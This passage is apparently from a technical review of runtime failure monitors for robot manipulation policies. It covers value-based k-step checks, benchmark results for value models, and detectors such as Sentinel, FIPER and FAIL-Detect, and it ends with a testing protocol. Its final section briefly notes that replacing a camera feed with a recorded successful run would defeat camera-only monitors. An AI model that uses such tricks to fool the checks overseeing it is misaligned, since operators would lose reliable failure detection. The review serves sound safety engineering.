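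### Points of no return

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how often an alarm came before failure was almost certain. They ran OpenVLA on ten long simulated tasks with a limit of 520 steps, and it succeeded in 51.6% of 500 rollouts. For 51 failures held out of training, they restored saved states and reran the policy four times from each one, with some randomness in its actions. The point of no return is the earliest tested state after which the estimated chance of success never again exceeds 10%, which with four tries per state means that none succeeds.

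Their detector predicts failure from the VLA's internal features, averaged over 40 steps. Before the point of no return, its AUROC was 0.71, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.79. This figure comes from 25 failures, compared with successful rollouts at matching times, so the length of the rollouts doesn't inflate it. The alarm threshold determines how many warnings are early enough:

| Threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning time |
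|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the strictest threshold, two thirds of failures trigger no alarm before the point of no return, and 14% of successes still trigger a false alarm. The warning times cover only the alarms that came early enough, so they don't describe a typical failure.

The points of no return are approximate. If each try has a 25% chance of success, all four will fail about 32% of the time. Late tries can also fail because time runs out, and only 0.2% succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left. Rogers and colleagues therefore left points after step 420 out of their AUROC calculation. The random actions can also change the result. In one rollout, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and some of the new tries happened to shake it free. A different recovery, such as pulling the arm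 back, could put the point of no return later in the rollout.

### A test protocol

These results suggest the following order for testing a k-step monitor:

1. **Fix the rules before collecting test rollouts.** Define success, the time limit and when a rollout ends, then fix the policy, value function, look-back and threshold. When Li, Fan and colleagues chose FIPER's settings on half of the rollouts and tested them on the other half, its time-weighted accuracy fell by an average of 0.040.

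2. **Record alarms without acting on them.** Save the value estimates, images, joint positions and actions at every step. In simulation, let successful rollouts continue to the time limit as well, and mark the moment of success so that later alarms don't count.

3. **Calculate the length-only ceiling.** This takes only the outcome and length of each rollout. If the ceiling is well above 0.5, a whole-rollout score is weak evidence.

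4. **Test a clock and a random score.** Put both through the same calibration and alarm rule as the Bellman error. The clock measures the benefit of waiting, and the random score measures the benefit of having more chances to raise an alarm.

5. **Compare rollouts at fixed moments.** Use a quarter, half and three quarters of the time limit, and report each task separately. Li, Fan and colleagues require at least five successes and five failures still running at each point.

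6. **Label when each failure begins.** A person should do this without seeing the alarms. An automatic rule such as "the object left the gripper" isn't enough, because apparent grasp losses also occur in successful rollouts. Report how long after this moment the alarm sounds, and count earlier alarms separately.

7. **Compare the false-alarm rate with the break-even rate.** Use fresh successful rollouts and realistic costs for the planned response. If the break-even rate is 1%, it takes 299 successes without a single false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower.

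8. **Branch from the alarms in simulation.** From each saved state, compare continuing with the robot's actual recovery behavior. First check that a restored run reproduces the original exactly, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did in 3,000 replays.

9. **Let the monitor intervene in a paired trial.** Use the same starting scenes with no monitor, with the k-step monitor, and with the same recovery triggered at timed or random moments. Beating random alarms isn't enough, since a deliberately reversed monitor in RESCUE did so on all four test sets. Give every version the same total time, including recovery, and count both the failures that the monitor rescues and the successes that it spoils.

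## Failures the check catches and failures it misses

The k-step check raises an alarm when the value estimate rises too little over the last k steps. It does not test directly whether an object has fallen or whether the robot is holding the right one, so it catches a failure only if the failure keeps the estimate from rising enough. A healthy run can cause a false alarm if its estimate also rises too little.

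| Event | Typical change in the estimate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the object | Falls or levels off | Alarm |
| The arm gets stuck | Stays flat | Alarm |
| The object leaves the camera's view | Levels off or falls | Alarm |
| The robot handles the wrong object fluently | Rises at the normal rate | No alarm |
| The network misreads the scene after an error | Keeps rising | No alarm until the estimate reaches its maximum |
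| The robot regrasps the object and then succeeds | Falls, then rises | False alarm |
| The robot aligns two parts slowly and carefully | Rises slowly | False alarm |
| The robot does the steps in a valid but unusual order | Rises unevenly | False alarm |
| Two stages of the task look the same | Jumps back | False alarm, or no alarms at all |

### How value models respond to errors

Liu and colleagues built RoboValue, a benchmark of 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots, to test how value models judge recorded attempts. For the failure tests, people controlled the robots to record sets of attempts. In each set, the attempts start with the same mistake, and the robot then carries on without correcting it, recovers, or tries to recover and fails. Annotators marked when each mistake began and ended, and when the result of a recovery became visible.

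The researchers tested specialized robot value models and general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol on 2,792 recordings, giving each model zero or one demonstration of the task. The value function in Bellman-Guided Retrials trains on hundreds or thousands of demonstrations of its own task, so these scores don't estimate its error rate, but they do show which mistakes value models can make.

The table gives five of the measures, under standard conditions:

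| Model | Forward progress | Reversal | Repeated scenes | Onset error | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 93.6 | 25.3 | 90.7 | 37.0% | 16.0% |
| RoboMeter-4B | 86.1 | 89.4 | 2.4 | 29.8% | 24.8% |
| RynnValue-4B | 73.2 | 81.7 | −23.9 | 41.3% | 23.2% |
| Flora | 94.2 | 83.4 | 90.5 | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 96.2 | 89.8 | 29.7% | 32.5% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 8B, one demonstration | 93.1 | 93.7 | 18.8 | 28.4% | 38.8% |

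Forward progress is the rank correlation between the value and elapsed time in successful recordings, multiplied by 100. In the reversal test, a recording plays forward and then backward, and the score is the average of the two halves' correlations with the correct direction. The repeated-scenes test measures forward progress in long tasks where the robot returns to similar-looking situations.

TOPReward-32B scored 93.6 on forward progress but 25.3 on reversal. If the forward half of the reversal test scored about the same as the forward-progress test, the backward half must have scored about −43. The model's values mostly kept rising while the task was being undone. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora handled both directions well.

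The value function in Bellman-Guided Retrials would avoid this mistake because it receives only the current images. When a recording plays backward, it gives the same estimates in reverse order. LIV, a RoboValue model that also receives a single frame, had the same low score, 8.3, on forward progress and reversal. But a single-frame network can't distinguish two stages that look alike. A model given earlier frames may still use them poorly, as the low repeated-scenes scores of RoboMeter and RynnValue show.

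The onset error is the time between the annotated start of a mistake and the start of the value's largest fall, as a share of the recording's length. The lowest average error under standard conditions was 25.5%, or about five seconds in a 20-second recording. If the start times of mistakes were spread evenly across the recording, always guessing the middle would do about as well. In one recording, RoboFAC's value fell near the real mistake but had fallen further earlier, during normal work, so the predicted onset was off by 45% of the recording's length. A runtime monitor could have raised a false alarm at that earlier fall.

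A case passes the recovery test only if the value has the right trend at every annotated stage. For example, the value should fall during the mistake, rise during a corrective attempt, and fall again if the attempt fails. The best model passed in 38.8% of cases, while guessing at random between two options at every stage would pass in about 17%.

Training on the task might improve some of these abilities more than others. After Liu and colleagues adapted ProcVLM-2B to each task with one demonstration, its forward-progress score rose from 51.1 to 91.4 and its reversal score from 47.4 to 91.2, but its recovery score stayed at about 21%. RoboValue also has a track for models trained on 100 demonstrations per task, but the published results don't cover it yet.

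### Errors that stop the estimate from rising

A stall is the easiest failure to catch. If the image doesn't change, a network that receives only the image must give the same output, so the Bellman error reaches k even if the estimate is badly wrong. With a network that also receives a history or the elapsed time, the check can miss a stall, because the output can keep rising while the scene stays the same.

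A dropped object usually lowers the value estimate because the robot has to grasp it again. In RoboValue, the values estimated by the 8B Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model trended downward during 69% to 74% of the initial mistakes, depending on what followed the mistake. The range was 54% to 66% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 36% to 40% for TOPReward-32B. The k-step check could catch more mistakes than these figures suggest because it doesn't need the value to fall. A flat value doesn't count as a downward trend in RoboValue, but it triggers the check within about k steps.

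When an object leaves the camera's view, nothing in the image looks like the next stage of the task, so the estimate should level off or fall. This outcome is less certain than it is for a stall, because the empty view may be unlike any training image.

### Errors that leave the estimate rising

Suppose a robot is supposed to put the red cup on a shelf but picks up the blue one. If it grasps, lifts and places the blue cup at the normal speed, every stage looks like progress. The value function in Bellman-Guided Retrials receives no instruction, so it has no information about which cup the user wanted.

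A value model that receives the instruction can still miss the mix-up. Liu and colleagues took successful recordings and compared the value gain under the correct instruction with the gain under an altered one. When they changed the object, Flora gave the correct instruction a larger gain in 80.8% of recordings and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 61.2%. When they changed the action instead, GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 94.1%. The 8B Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model gave both instructions the same gain in 72.1% of the object comparisons. Its values seem to depend on how closely a run resembles the demonstration the model was given, whatever the instruction.

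The value estimate can also keep rising after an obvious mistake. Among recordings where the robot carried on without correcting its error, the estimate trended upward after the error in 55% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 56% for Flora and 61% for the 8B Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model. The k-step check would still raise an alarm if the estimate rose too slowly, so these percentages aren't its miss rates.

A false rise can't continue forever, because the estimate has a maximum. Suppose a handle slips 60 steps before the task would have succeeded, and the estimate keeps improving by one step at each time step. After 60 steps, the network predicts that the task is complete and the estimate stops improving. With a look-back of 20 and a threshold of 17, the alarm sounds 77 steps after the slip. A timer set slightly above the normal task length would have sounded at about the same time.

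Even this late alarm requires a test of success that doesn't depend on the value function. If the program ends the attempt when the value function predicts completion, it will stop after 60 steps and record a success.

### Healthy runs that look like failures

**Regrasping.** A robot that loses its grip and immediately tries again may lose 25 steps, enough to trigger an alarm with a threshold of 17. The alarm then interrupts a recovery that was already working. Waiting while the value rises would avoid some of these interruptions but would also delay alarms for recoveries that are going to fail. With the 8B Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model, the value rose during 74% of the corrective attempts that later succeeded and 76% of those that later failed. It fell after only 48.5% of failed attempts, so waiting needs a time limit.

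**Slow contact.** Careful alignment can take many steps with little visible change, so it resembles a stall. Fluctuating value estimates make the two harder to tell apart. RoboValue's stability score for flawless demonstrations combines two factors: the value's net change divided by its total up-and-down movement, and the share of time in which the value changes at all. Flora had the best score among models without a demonstration, at 0.25. For a value that changed at every sample, this would mean that total movement was about four times the net change.

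**Unusual order.** A robot can set out a teapot before the cups or afterwards. If all the demonstrations use one order, the other order produces unfamiliar scenes in which the estimate may rise too slowly. Liu and colleagues compare the value gain for each subtask across valid orders:

consistency = (G − D) / (G + D)

G is the typical size of the gains, and D is how much they vary when the order changes. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.67, so D was about a fifth of G. The 8B Robo-Dopamine 2.0 model scored −0.41 on the tea-set task, so D was about 2.4 times G. The gain for placing the cup was substantially larger when it was placed last instead of first. A k-step check with such a model would compare both orders against the same expected progress and might flag one of them. Demonstrations in several orders should help.

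**Similar-looking stages.** Suppose a robot has to press a bell three times, and each press takes 40 steps and ends in the starting pose. The training labels for that pose are 120 steps left before the first press, 80 before the second and 40 before the third. A network given only the image learns their average, 80. Its estimate falls from 80 to about 40 during each press, then jumps back to 80 when the next one begins.

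With k = 20, a check 10 steps into the second press compares the new estimate of 70 steps left with the estimate of 50 from step 30 of the first press. The Bellman error is −50 − (−20 − 70) = 40 even though the run is perfect, so a fixed threshold of 17 gives a false alarm after every press but the last.

A network that predicts a distribution avoids these alarms but misses even a complete stall. It assigns equal probability to three stages 40 steps apart, which gives a standard deviation of 33 steps. The two-standard-deviation margin of Du and colleagues is then about 92 steps, while a complete stall produces an error of only 20. No threshold solves this. The value function needs the number of presses completed as an input, either from a memory or from a counter that the program supplies.

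### Why silence proves little

If no alarm sounds, the network's successive predictions roughly agree with each other, but they can all be wrong. Take a value function that predicts N steps to success at the start of a run that actually takes T steps. With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, the one-step Bellman errors over the whole run add up to the mistake in the first prediction:

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = T − N

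Suppose the network predicts 100 steps and the task takes 140. The errors must add up to 40 by the end, but they can all be zero for the first half of the run. A monitor can measure only the errors so far. Fujimoto and colleagues prove a discounted version, in which the value error of a state is the average Bellman error over the states that follow, divided by 1 − γ.

They also prove that missing data makes the problem worse. If a dataset leaves out states that the policy can reach, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on that dataset. Their example has two states and no rewards, so both correct values are 0. If the data contain only the step from the first state to the second, the Bellman error is zero for any C when the first state has value C and the second has value C/γ. When a value function learns only from successes, a gripper closed on nothing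 is one such missing state.

The effect was large in their experiments, where they trained value functions for an expert policy on data from noisier versions of that policy. On the noisiest data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a network trained to minimize the Bellman error reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.09, but its average value error was 50% of the average true value. An iterative method had a mean squared Bellman error of 144, about 1,600 times as large, but its average value error was only 25% of the average true value.

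Bellman error is a useful guide to value error in one situation. Fujimoto and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two when they used the policy's own data and compared only networks trained by the same algorithm. An engineer could therefore compare two saved versions of one value function by their average Bellman error on successful rollouts, but the comparison wouldn't show how either version responds to a dropped object.

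Constant mistakes in the value estimates cancel in the undiscounted check, so a new tablecloth that makes every scene look further from success by the same amount causes no false alarms. The same cancellation can hide an impossible task. If a jar's lid is glued shut, every estimate is far too optimistic while the arm approaches, but predicted progress still matches observed progress, so the check's error stays at zero until the lid fails to turn.

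### Monitoring the goal and the robot's plans

To catch a mistake that the robot carries out smoothly, a monitor needs access to the instruction. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, combine such a monitor with a check on the policy's plans in a system called Sentinel. A vision-language model takes the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the robot as failing or not. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, so this part suits mistakes that don't need an immediate response.

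The other part, STAC, detects erratic behavior. Many policies predict more actions than they execute, so successive action chunks overlap. Sentinel samples many chunks at each decision and measures how much successive sets of predictions differ over the shared steps. A policy that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right produces large differences. Sentinel adds up these differences over the rollout and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds the 95th percentile of sums from successful rollouts.

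| Test | Measure | Action consistency | GPT-4o | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box in simulation | Failures caught | 99% | 77% | 100% |
| Closing a box in simulation | False alarms | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Pushing a real chair | Failures caught | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Pushing a real chair | False alarms | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The box failures in this test were mostly erratic. In other simulated tests, where most failures were steady, such as stalling or drifting, action consistency caught only 44% of failures. Adding a vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased false alarms by 7 percentage points.

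The chair test included only ten successes and ten failures, and elapsed time alone also separated them perfectly. Both parts of Sentinel can benefit from longer rollouts, since one adds up its score and the other receives the elapsed time.

These tests also don't measure how often the vision-language model notices that an object is wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-4o, still had trouble with altered objects in RoboValue. When a task requires a particular object, a separate program that identifies the object in the gripper may be more reliable than a general question about progress.

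### Recognizing unfamiliar situations

When the estimate keeps rising after a slip, the cause is often an image unlike the training data. A separate novelty score can indicate that the estimate is unreliable. In their system FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues train a flow network to transform image features and robot readings from successful runs into random noise. During a run, the network maps familiar observations close to the center of the noise distribution and tends to map unfamiliar ones further away. The novelty score is the squared distance from the center.

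This score rose sharply when a square nut slipped out of the gripper in simulation, and when a two-armed robot dropped a hammer. Unlike the k-step check, it compares the current scene with past successes and doesn't need an earlier estimate from the same run. Computing it took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per step, fast enough for a robot that runs at 20 steps per second. Sentinel's action-consistency score took 1.45 seconds with 256 sampled chunks.

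FAIL-Detect's average accuracy, with failures and successes weighted equally, was about 75% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These averages use the best of several scores for each test, so a designer who picks one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues noticed that their scores sometimes relied more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. This reliance is a weakness when the detector is used alone, but it complements a value function that receives only images.

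Unfamiliar scenes don't always lead to failure, so FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, requires a second sign of trouble besides novelty. It scores novelty by comparing the outputs of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first network's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. The difference between their outputs is usually small for familiar observations and larger for new ones.

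The second score measures how scattered the policy's proposed actions are. The program samples many action chunks, sorts the positions into bins and calculates their entropy. If half the chunks go cleanly to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the variance is high but the entropy stays low, because the actions fill only a few bins. If the actions follow no clear pattern, they spread over many bins and the entropy is high.

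FIPER raises an alarm only when novelty and action uncertainty are both high over a short window. Its accuracy averaged 78% over five tasks, compared with 67% for novelty alone and 74% for action uncertainty alone. Accuracy ranged from 66% when sorting blocks to 96% when pushing a chair, though a check based only on elapsed time did as well or better on some of these tasks. FIPER would probably miss a policy that confidently picks up the wrong object when that object is familiar, since neither score would rise.

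### Reading failure from the policy's outputs and features

Sampling hundreds of action chunks is slow, and a single chunk may contain enough information to detect a failure. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates two numbers from the policy's normal output. The first is the average squared difference between the overlapping parts of successive chunks. The second is the overall size of the commands in the current chunk, which can grow when the robot makes large corrections. A small network with memory combines these numbers with the elapsed time and a description of the task. It adds about 3 milliseconds per call.

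SAFE instead uses the VLA's internal features, which describe the scene and the instruction in detail but require access to the model's internals. Huang and colleagues argue that these features also mix information about the robot's behavior with information about the scene's appearance, so a detector trained on them can learn details that don't carry over to new tasks.

They trained ActProbe and SAFE on the same 50 rollouts per task, including failures, and compared the highest scores in the first quarter of each rollout. The AUROC values for tasks that neither detector had seen in training were:

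| Policy and benchmark | ActProbe | SAFE, version without memory |
|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.714 | 0.589 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.615 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.738 | 0.710 |

On tasks seen in training, the two were almost equal, with averages of 0.773 and 0.762. ActProbe's advantage on new tasks may partly reflect elapsed time, which ActProbe receives as an input, because a quarter of a long failure contains more steps than a quarter of a short success. Scoring all rollouts at the same step would settle this.

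ActProbe, trained only in simulation, made the correct decision in 11 of 24 trials on a real humanoid robot, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from coin tosses. SAFE was correct in 5 trials and a simple action-consistency score in 1. ActProbe transferred better than the others, but this test doesn't justify relying on it without calibration on the real robot.

Action signals help a k-step monitor most when the value estimate is misleading but the policy hesitates or makes large corrections. They help less when the robot stalls under small, steady commands, which the value estimate should catch.

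### Checking an action before the robot executes it

The k-step check raises an alarm only after something has gone wrong. To prevent a mistake, a monitor has to judge each action before the robot takes it. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) train a function Q(s, a) that predicts the lowest safety margin from state s onward if the robot takes action a and then follows its policy.

The margin at each moment combines three scores:

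- **Visibility** measures whether the target object is in the camera's view and how close it is to the center.
- **Recognizability** measures how closely the scene resembles the demonstrations.
- **Graspability** measures how well the gripper's pose after the proposed action matches a good grasp on the target.

A small network changes the weights during the task, since the gripper has to block part of the view when it closes around the object. Subtracting a learned threshold from the weighted sum gives the margin h(s, a), which is positive when the attempt still looks viable. The rule for Q takes the minimum of present and future margins:

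Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γQ(s′, a′)}

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy will take there. Suppose the margins over the next four steps are 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5. Without discounting, Q is −0.1, so the monitor rejects the action even though three of the four margins are comfortable. The sum of these margins would be 1.4, which would hide the problem.

When Q is close to zero or negative, the controller adjusts the action in the direction that increases Q. This can keep the arm from pushing an object out of view. It should also help when the arm reaches for the wrong object, because the grasp score refers to a specific target, but only if a vision program locates that target correctly.

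Q has to learn from both failures and successes. Ahmed and Begum collected about 500 rollouts per task, about 40% of them failures, in a visual copy of the real scene built from 100 photographs. Their safety claim covers object shifts of up to 5 cm and rotations of up to 30 degrees. Outside that range, Q can be as wrong as any other learned value. The k-step check is still useful as a second layer because it compares a prediction with what happened afterwards.

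### Combining several alarms

A designer who adds a second monitor has to decide whether one alarm is enough to stop the robot. Sentinel stops it when either part raises an alarm, while FIPER requires both. Römer and colleagues tested both rules with the same two scores:

| Threshold | Both required: failures caught, false alarms | Either is enough: failures caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59%, 13% | 93%, 57% |
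| Time-varying band | 72%, 16% | 98%, 82% |
| Separate for each timestep | 91%, 35% | 100%, 95% |

Acting on an alarm from either monitor caught almost every failure but interrupted most successful runs. In general, if two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, acting on either can raise the combined rate to 10%. Calibrating each to 2.5% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

Accepting an alarm from either monitor makes sense when the two cover different failures. A k-step check for stalls and a vision-language model for wrong objects would rarely flag the same mistake, so requiring both alarms would miss most failures of each kind. Requiring both is better when each signal, such as an unfamiliar scene or an uncertain action, is only weak evidence of the same problem on its own.

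The program can also use a novelty score to decide when to trust the value estimate. A rising estimate is poor evidence of progress when the scene is very unfamiliar, so the program could ignore the rise and start a short timer that raises an alarm unless the scene becomes familiar again before it runs out. This rule needs its own calibration because a new towel color or a moved lamp could keep the novelty score high throughout a successful run.

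### Changed cameras and altered physics

The k-step check would treat a frozen camera feed as a stall and raise an alarm. It would miss a failure if the feed were replaced with a recording of a successful run, because the value estimate would rise on schedule whatever the real arm was doing. Any monitor that relies only on the camera feed has the same weakness. Comparing the images with the arm's joint readings could reveal the replay, unless the real arm happened to move in the same way.

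Ordinary changes in appearance affect some value models much more than others. When Liu and colleagues changed the background, lighting and clutter, TOPReward-8B's forward-progress score fell from 81.5 to 63.9, while Flora's fell only from 94.2 to 93.1. The 10 cm camera shift that FAIL-Detect tolerated in simulation was also an ordinary disturbance, whereas someone trying to deceive the monitor could choose a change that keeps the monitor's score low.

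Changes in physics are easier to detect if they slow the task. Römer and colleagues twisted a rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent as a robot folded it into a pretzel. FIPER was no more accurate than a clock on this task, which also included new starting positions for the rope. Du and colleagues' trials also changed the physics, with a slippery film and an invisible barrier, and retries triggered by the k-step check helped in those trials. The check can't detect a physical change that affects neither the pace of the task nor the camera images. For example, it raises no alarm if a robot grips a carton hard enough to damage its contents but lifts it on schedule.
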